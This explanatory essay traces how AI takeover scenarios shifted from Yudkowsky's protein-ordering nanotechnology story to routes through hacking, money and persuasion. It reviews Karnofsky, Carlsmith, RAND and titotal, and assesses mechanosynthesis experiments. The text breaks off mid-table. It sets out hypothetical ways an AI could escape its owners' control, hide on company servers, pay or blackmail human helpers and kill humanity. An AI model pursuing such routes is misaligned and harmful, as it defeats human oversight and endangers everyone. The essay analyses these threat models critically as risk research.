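# How AI takeover scenarios moved from nanotechnology to persuasion and cyberattack

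## What an AI takeover story has to explain

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have told two main kinds of story about how it could overpower humanity. In the older kind, an AI orders custom-made proteins by post and uses them to build microscopic machines. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) made this kind well known. In the newer kind, an AI breaks into computers, obtains money and hires people.

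A takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how an AI takeover could happen, offered as an illustration and not as a forecast. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without killing people. Some writers define takeover differently. In a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked whether AI could defeat humanity in the literal sense of killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and he set subtle manipulation aside. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power while going egregiously against their developers' intentions. It excludes power that people sell to AIs in bargains the AIs largely keep. That exclusion matters for scenarios in which AIs gain power through money, because an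 AI could become dominant by trading honestly. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) allows for an AI that rises mainly by selling goods and services people want but still ends up with power nobody meant it to have.

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using some representation of how the world works. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it run programs, search the web and send messages, and by letting it continue from one step to the next.

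A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every kind of thinking, including science and strategy. Yudkowsky's protein story requires one from the start, while newer scenarios often begin with a less capable AI. Sable, the AI in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, starts as a commercial product and does not become superintelligent until three years later. But even Sable has abilities that present models lack, such as running a single train of thought across 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the makers of a video version dropped these abilities and used a scaled-up language model of the current type instead, to show that a dangerous scenario may not require a major design breakthrough.

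Karnofsky argued that an AI takeover does not require superintelligence. He imagined an AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more. Using published estimates of computing costs, he reckoned that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Carlsmith also assumes less than superintelligence. His systems beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. But he cautions that outdoing the best individual workers falls far short of outdoing the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, possibly including AI that does what they want.

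### The five links

Whatever its technology, a takeover scenario has to supply five links:

1. the AI's freedom to act outside its owners' control;
2. resources, chiefly money and computing power;
3. hands in the physical world;
4. a way to defeat or disarm human opposition;
5. self-sufficiency, meaning the AI's ability to keep its power, chips and repairs going without human workers.

An AI runs on somebody's computers, and the owner can watch it, restrict it or switch it off. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) list four ways around such restrictions. The AI can act through people and institutions, copy itself or build tools, hack or dismantle the restriction, or do something its designers never foresaw. They assume an arbitrarily powerful agent and take no view on whether one will exist, so the list doesn't show how easily a real AI could use any of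 these routes. An AI could also escape control without leaving its owner's computers. Karnofsky describes AIs that recruit human allies to rent servers for them, and others that stay on a company's machines, pretend to do profitable work and use the server farm as a headquarters.

The hard part of acquiring resources is getting the first money and servers. Once an AI has them, it can run copies of itself that earn or steal more money, then use that money to rent chips and run more copies. Carlsmith notes that how far this loop runs depends on the AI's starting position and the competition it faces.

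Software can send instructions almost anywhere, but it cannot move objects by itself. The Sociable, summarising a report on AI and human extinction by the American research organisation RAND, gives two ways an AI could act physically, through help from people or through robots capable of general work. People are the option available now, and Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to get them to cooperate. How much an AI could do with robots depends on how many factories, vehicles and laboratories people have automated before the takeover attempt begins. Even the protein-by-post story starts with laboratory workers filling the order.

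Opposition might come from armies, police, companies that shut the AI down, or other AI systems that still obey their users. In some scenarios the AI wins by force, using an engineered disease or an attack that disables military equipment. In others it avoids a fight, as in one of Karnofsky's versions, where an AI headquarters acquires enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

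Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test of self-sufficiency in January 2026. She asked whether AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died, using whatever chips, factories and robots they had. At first they would have to maintain power stations and data centres. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up new buildings to hold them. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary abilities, but she thought it more likely than not that a self-sufficient population of AIs would exist within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra about the forecast, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at under 10% even within twenty years.

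### Disempowerment and extinction

Disempowerment means that people permanently lose their say over the future, and extinction means that everyone is dead. Many scenarios treat the two as one outcome, although different steps are needed to explain each.

Suppose an AI makes all the important decisions for a society, while people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions to dig ore, repair cables and run chip factories. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything humans do at a reasonable cost, and he guesses that it would take tens of millions of people. Such an AI would have taken over without being self-sufficient, and if it then killed its workers, its own power supply would fail. A blog post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, adds that an AI could not safely assume it would manage without people. Chipmaking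 skills are local and hard to copy, and the AI would have to test its command of the whole supply chain before it could be confident of replacing the people in it.

An AI that depends on people in this way leaves them some leverage. Lee hopes the humans in his example would refuse to put up with the arrangement, and workers who can refuse are a form of opposition. An AI that rules through people therefore has to keep supplying the fourth link until it has the fifth.

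Yudkowsky and Soares build the same dependence into their plot. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable wants to weaken human control without losing the infrastructure that people still run, so it designs a virus that lets it choose whom to save. The virus causes cancers, Sable's copies supply personalised cures, and humanoid robots take over the work of the dead. Extinction comes later, after Sable has made itself superintelligent and turned to molecular machines. The book's website, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, still treats that technology as a likely frontier for AI.

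Killing everyone also makes the fourth link much harder. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer described his team's search for ways an AI could cause extinction. They judged that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team did think that a combination of pathogens could come close to total lethality, but the AI would still have to reach communities that cut themselves off. An AI that wanted only to rule could ignore those communities. To cause extinction, it would also have to keep working after the society that supported it had collapsed.

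Vermeer's team concluded that an extinction attempt would fail if it lacked any one of four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding the plan, and the ability to keep operating without humans. The five links don't cover the first, which is a matter of motive, but they overlap closely with the other three.

Disempowerment could still lead to extinction or mass death. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND report, one participant argues that an AI already in control could cause extinction more easily and would have no need to hurry. It could set some people against others, or wait until it no longer needed anyone. Greenblatt guesses that, given a takeover, there is a 25% chance of literal extinction. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35%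 of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Much of the estimate depends on a guess that AIs might care slightly about keeping people alive, which would take a minute share of their eventual resources.

### Seeking power and getting it

Carlsmith's argument for taking AI risk seriously has six premises, and he uses separate premises for AI systems seeking power and for their succeeding. The fourth is that some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars. The fifth is that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, whether by one AI or by many. He put the chance that all six premises are true and lead to catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

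Between the two premises, Carlsmith lists eleven mechanisms through which an AI might gain power. He does this partly to be concrete and partly to warn that getting from "seeks power" to "gets/keeps power" is "non-trivial". The table sorts his mechanisms by link, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Link | Mechanisms on Carlsmith's list | An obstacle at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from its owners | Secrecy, hacking | Computer defences improve along with the AI's skill |
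| Resources | Computing power, money, enhancement of its own capabilities | Chips are in high demand, and a factory for them costs billions of dollars |
| Hands | Automated infrastructure, human labour, new technology | Experiments take laboratories, workers and time |
| Defeating opposition | Social influence, coordination between copies, destructive capacity | Other AI systems help the defenders |
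| Self-sufficiency | Automated infrastructure, in part | People still do some of the essential work |

An AI could succeed at one row and fail at another. It might be an excellent hacker with a fortune in stolen currency but have no factory that runs without staff. Or it might win over thousands of devoted followers but be discovered when they start to build, because manufacturing on any scale is hard to hide. The last row has little detail because Carlsmith writes about disempowerment, and an AI can disempower people while it still needs them.

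Suppose an AI had an 80% chance of completing each of the five links, given success at the ones before. Its chance of completing all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Within a single link, one working method is enough, so having more methods raises the chance of success. If the AI had three independent ways of acting in the physical world, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Kovarik and colleagues give their extinction argument the same structure, joining its main premises by "and" and the ways round a restriction by "or". The percentages here are invented, and real methods would seldom be independent, since an AI caught trying the first might lose its chance at the other two. But the structure explains why refuting one method doesn't rule out a link, and why a story with four vivid links still doesn't produce a takeover if the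 fifth fails.

Much of the disbelief about takeover scenarios concerns the third and fifth links. The physical-world objection is the argument that an AI cannot defeat humanity because it lacks bodies, experiments, industry or an understanding of the physical world. In the early scenarios, the AI gets around this by building its own machinery molecule by molecule. The newer scenarios follow digital routes, in which the AI seeks power through persuasion, hacking or money. It starts with no physical machinery of its own, so it needs people to do physical work for it. People still disagree about whether this human help answers the objection or only moves it to a later step, when the AI must either keep its helpers working for it or find a way to replace them.

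## Early scenarios: molecular nanotechnology and robot armies

### Robot revolts in fiction

In the oldest stories about machines defeating humanity, people have already given the machines bodies. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, takes place at a factory that sells artificial workers to the whole world. Its customers put the robots into their industries and armies, so the robots win easily when they rebel. They kill everyone except one man. But one of the humans has burned the formula for making robots, and the robots, who can't make more of themselves without it, beg the survivor to rediscover it.

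In *The Terminator* (1984), the American military puts a defence computer network, Skynet, in charge of its weapons. Skynet starts a nuclear war, and automated factories then build machines that hunt the survivors. The supercomputer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* and its 1970 film adaptation takes over without a robot army. The American government gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles, and it rules by threatening to fire them, while people continue to do the world's physical work on its orders.

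In all three plots, people must first give the AI the equipment it needs to take over. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks of human extinction, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that nobody is likely to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, because the people who run nuclear forces are cautious and would fear a hack. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described a takeover that doesn't depend on people handing over such equipment. An AI with molecular nanotechnology, he wrote, "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion".

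### Drexler's self-copying assembler

Molecular nanotechnology refers to proposed machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, by placing individual atoms or molecules. The best-known version of the idea comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler took ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in every living cell, as proof that machines of this size could follow a program and build complicated objects. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a chain in the order given. The chain folds into a protein, whose shape largely determines what it can do. Some proteins cut or join other molecules, and some act as struts, bearings or motors.

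Proteins make poor engineering material, though, because they stop working when they dry out, freeze or get too hot. Drexler therefore proposed using them only as a first set of tools. Engineers would design new proteins and get bacteria to make them. Some of these proteins would hold a large molecule still while pressing a small one against it at exactly the right spot, so that the two bonded. Positioning reactive molecules mechanically in this way, instead of letting them mix at random, is called mechanosynthesis. The protein machines would use it to build a second generation of machines out of metal, ceramic or diamond. Later writers often call the favoured material diamondoid. It is a stiff, cage-like carbon structure resembling diamond.

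Drexler gave the name "assemblers" to the most capable second-generation machines. He imagined a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device would read instructions from a molecular tape, and conveyors would bring molecules to the arm. An assembler could bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern, so it could build almost anything engineers could design, including more assemblers.

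In 1986 biochemists could not design a large protein that would fold as intended. Drexler thought this was less of an obstacle than it looked, because designing proteins that fold predictably is a different problem from predicting how natural proteins fold. Natural proteins evolved without any pressure to fold in ways people can predict, but an engineer can choose chains whose behaviour is easy to work out. Yudkowsky's later scenario begins with a design problem of this kind.

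Drexler used the example of Leonardo da Vinci to defend planning machines that nobody could yet build. Leonardo understood geometry and leverage, so he could draw workable gears and ball bearings centuries before anyone could make parts precise enough for them. His flying machines could never have worked, because he knew nothing of aerodynamics. Drexler believed that the science of chemical bonds was good enough for assemblers, like the bearings, to be designed before they could be built. His critics thought assemblers were more like the flying machines, for chemical and experimental reasons covered in the next section.

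Assemblers also had a practical advantage over ordinary self-replicating robots. Drexler thought that a network of automated factories, mines and power stations could eventually reproduce itself without human labour. But such a network has to make every kind of part it contains, and making its computer chips alone takes a great deal of equipment. A smaller robotic system could use chips made elsewhere, but it would then depend on the supplier. An assembler's parts are atoms, which don't have to be manufactured. Chip factories are among the hardest items in Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, and the AI in a nanotechnology scenario never needs one.

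### A tonne in 20 hours

Drexler estimated how fast an assembler-based system could copy itself. He counted the arms, the tape reader, the chemical processors and a small mechanical computer, arrived at fewer than 150 million atoms, and rounded up to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, close to the rate at which fast enzymes process molecules, the system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion copies. Together they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint most of this passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, but end it at the one-ton figure.

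Rounder numbers make the growth easier to follow. Suppose the first machine weighs one picogram, a trillionth of a gram, which is about the weight of a bacterium. Suppose also that the total mass doubles every 20 minutes. After *n* doublings it is 2ⁿ picograms. A tonne is 10¹⁸ picograms, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(10¹⁸) = 18 × log₂(10) ≈ 18 × 3.32 ≈ 59.8.

Machines that double in number every 20 minutes go through 60 doublings in 20 hours. If they weigh a tonne at the end, they weigh about a milligram after ten hours and about two kilograms after 17, and half of the tonne appears in the last 20 minutes. This suits a takeover scenario that relies on surprise, because there is almost nothing to find until it is nearly too late.

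The time needed depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting weight. A first machine a thousand times lighter would need only ten more doublings, or a little over three hours. At one doubling a day, the full growth would take two months.

The calculation assumes that raw material and energy never run short. Bacteria in good conditions can double about as fast as Drexler's replicators, but they don't grow to a tonne overnight because they run out of food. In Yudkowsky's 2022 version, the machines take their carbon from the air. A cubic metre of air contains about 0.2 grams of carbon, nearly all of it in carbon dioxide. A tonne of machines made mostly of carbon would use up all the carbon in about five million cubic metres of air, half of it during the final 20 minutes. Splitting carbon dioxide into carbon and oxygen takes at least 33 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon, so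 the last doubling would need an average of about 14 megawatts, equal to all the strong sunlight falling on two football pitches, even with perfect efficiency.

Growth could still be fast if the machines spread out as they multiplied, because they could reach more air and light. But spreading takes time, and machines running on sunlight would stop at night, which alone would interrupt a 20-hour schedule almost anywhere on Earth. The calculation also starts with a working machine, so it leaves out the months or years of design and failed experiments before the first one.

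### Two dangers become one

Drexler warned that self-copying machines, in the form of tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria", could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnology enthusiasts had named this danger gray goo. In a later edition of the book, Drexler complained that a misreading of it had misled the public, and that the reaction had made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade.

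In the same chapter of the 1986 book, Drexler also warned that advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. When he combined the two technologies, however, the threat he described came from a government rather than from the AI itself. Automated engineering would speed up the development of assemblers, he wrote, and a state that had both could discard its citizens because it would no longer need them as workers, soldiers or administrators.

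Sixteen years later, the two dangers were still separate entries on a well-known list. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked sudden causes of human extinction roughly by likelihood. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, with nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulated universe in between. His example of badly programmed superintelligence was an AI that turns the solar system into a giant calculator because someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem. He assumed that the AI's "enormous intellectual advantage" would give it the power to do this but did not explain how, though he offered a scenario in 2014. In Yudkowsky's chapter, the AI gains that power through nanotechnology, by designing the molecular machines that human engineers have not managed to design and using them for physical work that software cannot do.

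### Yudkowsky's chain, link by link

Yudkowsky was at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California when he drafted the chapter, in 2006. His scenario has five steps.

The AI first solves the protein folding problem, at least well enough to write DNA sequences for proteins that will do particular jobs. It has to design a set of proteins that assemble in a liquid into a working machine, which takes more than predicting the shape of one protein.

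It then emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and deliver it by courier. Up to this point, the AI has used only an internet connection and, presumably, money to pay the laboratories. Yudkowsky noted that many laboratories already offered this service and that some advertised a 72-hour turnaround.

Next it finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing their contents under the right conditions. This person needs no special skill and doesn't have to know what the mixture is for.

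In the beaker, the proteins assemble themselves into a "very primitive" machine that resembles a ribosome but takes instructions from outside. Yudkowsky suggested sending the instructions as patterned sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the same method under the name "broadcast architecture". A sensor on the molecular arm picks up acoustic, electrical or chemical signals from an outside computer, and the signals can also carry power. The first machine can be very simple because the computer that controls it stays outside the beaker.

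In the last step, the AI uses the primitive machine to build a better one, and repeats this until it has self-copying molecular nanotechnology. This one step covers Drexler's whole programme, from protein tools to assemblers.

Yudkowsky said that all of this might "imaginably" take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem. A laboratory with a 72-hour turnaround would take three of those days, leaving four for delivery, mixing and every later generation of machines. If the first set of proteins failed, a second order would bring the laboratory time alone to six days, so the schedule works only if the AI's designs are right on the first or second attempt.

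He acknowledged that the scenario was speculative and limited to what he could think of. An AI thinking a million times faster than a person would fit more than 19,000 years of thinking into the same week. "I don't know. I'm not that smart," he wrote of what it might come up with, but he suggested a faster courier, a way to combine existing technologies with simple proteins, or a use for electric fields in steering the chemistry of living things.

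Yudkowsky considered the particular steps less important than the kind of search the AI would carry out. He compared it to breaking into a computer, where an attacker combines several minor flaws to gain full control and tries another path whenever one is blocked. The AI's goal would be "rapid infrastructure", his term for a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He argued that molecular nanotechnology would qualify because its basic operations are fast and atoms provide an unlimited stock of identical parts.

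### The versions of 2013 and 2022

Yudkowsky told the story again in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), a set of imagined questions and answers about whether automation causes unemployment. His questioner asks what will happen to poor people who own no shares in the companies that own superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky replies that the question misunderstands what a superintelligence is. It would ignore the "digital counters that humans call money" and look for the fastest way to increase its power in the real world, so it would order proteins rather than sit in the basement of an investment bank trading stocks for its owners.

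When the questioner asks where the AI would get its electricity, the answer is that self-copying machines could take planets apart to build a shell of solar collectors around the sun. Because the AI never buys power, people have no supply to cut off. In many of the newer scenarios, by contrast, the AI goes after money first.

The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. The essay lists reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the full range of problems that people can, to kill everyone. The protein story illustrates his second reason, the claim that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the world could easily gain overwhelming power that did not depend on human infrastructure.

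In this telling, the machines that come out of the beaker build "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. Perhaps they join up into tiny rockets or jets and ride high-altitude winds around the world. They enter people's blood, hide there and attack on a timer, so that everyone on Earth dies "within the same second".

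| | 2008 chapter | 2013 Anti-FAQ | 2022 *AGI Ruin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Online laboratories, some with a 72-hour turnaround | Online peptide laboratories | Any of many firms that turn emailed sequences into proteins |
| Human helper | Someone the AI pays, blackmails or fools | None mentioned | Someone the AI bribes or persuades, who doesn't know it is an AI |
| First machine | Ribosome-like, perhaps controlled by sound | Artificial ribosome controlled by sound | First-stage "nanofactory" |
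| Final machines | Self-copying molecular nanotechnology "or beyond" | Diamondoid nanotechnology, after two earlier stages | Diamondoid bacteria |
| Stated time | About a week | None | None |
| Result | The AI can rearrange the solar system | The AI moves atoms into any structure it wants | Everyone dies at once |

Only the 2022 version includes a method of killing people. In the other two, humanity dies as a side effect of an AI using the planet's matter for something else. Killing everyone at once also solves a problem from the previous section, because it leaves nobody to resist and no remote communities to hunt down.

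Yudkowsky also used the 2022 essay to answer an old criticism. People used to ask him how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He remarked that he heard the question less often after AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins with great accuracy. AlphaFold 2 was strong evidence that computers could do the part of the first step that critics had questioned. It is weaker evidence that anyone could design new proteins that work together to build things, because it predicts the shapes of proteins it is given.

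### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky called the protein story in *AGI Ruin* his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. In mathematics, a lower bound is a figure that the true value cannot fall below. The lower-bound argument is that if one method is feasible, a superintelligence could do at least that well, so the method it actually used could only be better.

The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p*(*m*) be the AI's chance of winning by method *m*, and suppose that the AI can compare methods and picks the best. Its chance of winning is then

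max *p*(*m*) ≥ *p*(nanotechnology),

where the maximum covers every method open to it. If nanotechnology would almost certainly work, the AI would almost certainly win, whether it used nanotechnology or something nobody has thought of. This is why Yudkowsky could be so relaxed about the details. To object that an AI would not order proteins by post is to say that it would do something else, and it would do something else only if that looked at least as good.

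If *p*(nanotechnology) is close to zero, the inequality establishes almost nothing about the AI's chances by other means. Yudkowsky thought *p*(nanotechnology) was high because people had already analysed in some detail what molecular machines could do at a minimum, and that minimum was enough to kill everyone. In a later remark that Mayer quotes in an online comment, Yudkowsky directs people to *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book. Whether the argument still holds if the chemistry doesn't work is a separate dispute, which comes up again in the discussion of newer routes.

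In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for assuming so much power. He was writing for people who might one day design an AI, and he recommended that they treat absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption. He argued that if an AI would hurt people when it had unlimited power, its design was wrong, whatever power it actually had. That advice can be sound even if nanotechnology is impossible, just as a bridge designer can sensibly assume winds stronger than any that will blow. But it is advice about design, and it gives no reason to believe that an AI could take over.

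### Five jobs for one technology

Turchin explains in his essay why nanotechnology was so convenient for stories in which AI kills everyone. He lists five jobs it does at once and describes the trouble an AI would have doing each without it.

In these scenarios, nanotechnology lets the AI prepare without anyone noticing until the molecular machines strike. An AI building ordinary robots would need visible factories, which its enemies would attack before it had finished. Nanotechnology also lets the AI kill everyone at the same moment, so nobody has time to fight back.

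Nanotechnology also makes the AI independent of people. Turchin considers this the most important job, because an AI needs constant electricity and humans do not, so survivors could disable the AI by wrecking the power grid. The fourth job is quick construction. Turchin allows a few weeks to make the DNA and a few days for the first machines to multiply, which is slower than Yudkowsky's week but still fast enough to outpace rivals.

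The last job is to provide better computing. An AI running in a few data centres is exposed to air strikes, sabotage, shutdown codes and power cuts. If it could move into molecular computers with their own energy supply, it would escape all of these and become much more intelligent. Without that gain in intelligence, Turchin expects other AIs would soon catch up.

These jobs cover most of what a takeover scenario has to explain. The machines let the AI act physically, defeat human opposition, keep the AI running afterwards, and provide computing power, which is one of its main resources. The scenario then has to explain only how the AI gets the freedom to act and enough money to pay a laboratory. Without nanotechnology, a writer has to find a separate explanation for each of the four parts and make them work together. But if the scenario relies on nanotechnology and the machines don't work,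 all four parts fail. Turchin adds that defenders can also use the five jobs to identify where to intervene, for instance by shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories or developing ways to detect the machines.

To show what the alternative would involve, Turchin describes a takeover in a world where nanotechnology is impossible and no AI is vastly smarter than people. An AI gains control of one country through a human figurehead. It then builds robots that build more robots, and finally attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. Many of the robots are humanoid so that they can operate machinery designed for people. Turchin guesses that the building stage might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy while staying hidden. He admits that hiding it could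 be hard, so people could see the takeover coming, unlike in the nanotechnology scenarios.

### The person who mixes the vials

Even Yudkowsky's chain needs a human at its third step to open the parcel, though the 2013 wording does not mention one. In the remark that Mayer quotes, Yudkowsky says an AI on the internet would start by getting people to do things for it, since many would be happy to help, and would stop needing them once it had its nanofactories.

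Yudkowsky already counted persuasion as part of intelligence. In his 2008 chapter, he complained that people who hear the word "superintelligence" think of chess and mathematics, and forget that such an AI might also be far better than any human at persuading people and manipulating social situations. *AGI Ruin* lists several levels of ability at which a hostile AI would become deadly, and only some of them involve nanotechnology. Others include the ability to break into enough computers to build a more intelligent successor, or to treat people as "manipulable machinery" through any two-way channel.

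Digital routes to takeover played small roles in the early scenarios. The AI needed an internet connection, a modest payment and help from one gullible or greedy person for perhaps an afternoon.

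## Chemical and experimental objections to the nanotechnology scenario

Having a helper mix proteins in a beaker for an afternoon is enough only if the proteins form the right machines. Critics have given three reasons to doubt that they would. First, stiff machines that copy themselves atom by atom may be impossible. Second, they may be possible but out of reach for anyone who starts with proteins in water, in which case the AI would need a proper laboratory. Third, building them may take years of experiments, in which case an AI could have them eventually, but not in a week and probably not in secret.

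Each objection needs its own evidence. A failed experiment is weak evidence that a machine is impossible but fairly good evidence that building one would take time.

### The nanofactory plan

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined how far anyone had got towards building the machines in Yudkowsky's story. The physicist traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and found no scientific paper that used it. But scientists had worked on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, and one group had hoped to turn it into a factory.

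Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, informally started the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn natural gas or acetylene into diamondoid products. titotal lists four stages in the group's plan: get mechanosynthesis to work on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures under computer control, run huge numbers of assembly lines in parallel, and build a nanofactory that can make another nanofactory. The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

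The Nanofactory Collaboration had very little money. It valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $200,000 a year between 2001 and 2007, and thought it needed $1 million to $5 million. As far as titotal could tell, everything on the collaboration's publication list was theory or computer simulation.

titotal picked one of these papers to show what the work involved. It concerned a tool for putting two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leaving them there. A bricklayer can let go of a brick, but at this scale the tool has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break that bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away.

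The simulated tool was a diamondoid cage with two germanium or silicon atoms at its corners, which held the carbon pair. When the tool touched the diamond, the system's energy fell by about 3 electronvolts (eV), so the carbon would bond to the surface readily. (Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes between 3 and 4 eV.) Withdrawing the tool and leaving the carbon behind required overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 eV. Pulling on the tool could supply that much energy, but nothing ensured that the carbon would stay on the surface, and the system ended up at a lower energy if the pair came away with the tool. In the simulated withdrawals, the germanium tool failed four times out of five and the silicon tool failed every time. The calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tip could be ruined if it pulled hydrogen from its neighbour.

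*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, published later, in 2006, reported much better results. In simulation, the germanium tool worked at up to 300 kelvin (K), about room temperature, and could fit a third carbon pair between two others. The calculations took more than 100,000 processor-hours, according to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*. titotal, discussing what is probably the same paper, thought it odd that the system went to the higher-energy state every time, but admitted not knowing enough about how such simulations treat pulling. The result may not be so odd, because pulling on a row of bonds breaks the one that gives way under the least force, and that need not leave the system at its lowest energy. Only an experiment could show which simulation was more accurate.

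### Ten months with diamond

In 2006 a US National Research Council committee reached much the same view of the whole field. It found no experimental results that would let anyone predict whether such manufacturing was feasible, and it recommended experiments.

Philip Moriarty, a sceptical physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team that joined the collaboration. In 2004 he had called even the basic carbon-placing reaction nearly impossible in practice, partly because he could not see how one tool would find another. He had also lost count of the experiments in which a molecule stuck permanently to his microscope tip. The experiments began in October 2008 with $3 million in funding.

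Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged microscope tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare. Without sharp images, the team could not have checked whether a carbon pair had landed. After about a year the team switched to silicon, where it flipped an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force alone.

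titotal concluded that diamondoid mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current rate of research, Drexler-style nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they ever came. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. He pointed out that nobody had yet used a scanning microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

Moriarty's experience is good evidence that a mundane obstacle, such as repairing a tip, can stop a project that looks sound in simulation. His team never got far enough to try placing carbon on diamond, so the project's failure doesn't show that it can't be done. The 60-year figure is a guess based partly on the impression that research had stopped.

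### Mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026

The research had moved into a company. The chemist Damian Allis writes in the author's note to *Between the Protein and the Flywheel* (2026) that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 with two of the field's best-known proponents. Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. For years its scientists filed patents instead of publishing. Their first experimental paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, came out in August 2025.

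An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures a tiny current to work out where the atoms are. CBN's method reverses this arrangement by standing tall molecules on a silicon surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule serves as both the needle that produces the image and the tool that does the chemistry.

The tool for adding carbon is a diamondoid cage on three legs, with a germanium atom on top holding two carbon atoms. An iodine atom caps the carbon until it is needed. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) removed the cap with a voltage, lined the tool up with a prepared spot on the chip, and switched the voltage off. They then brought the two surfaces together until a bond formed, and pulled them apart. If the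 germanium–carbon bond broke, the carbon stayed on the chip.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper from the same company, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on bare silicon, where it often pulled out a silicon atom instead of depositing its carbon. When they replaced the tool's germanium with carbon and shortened its legs, it only removed silicon. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview from a cryonics publication, also covers an earlier experiment on removing hydrogen.

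| Operation | Surface | Successes | Source |
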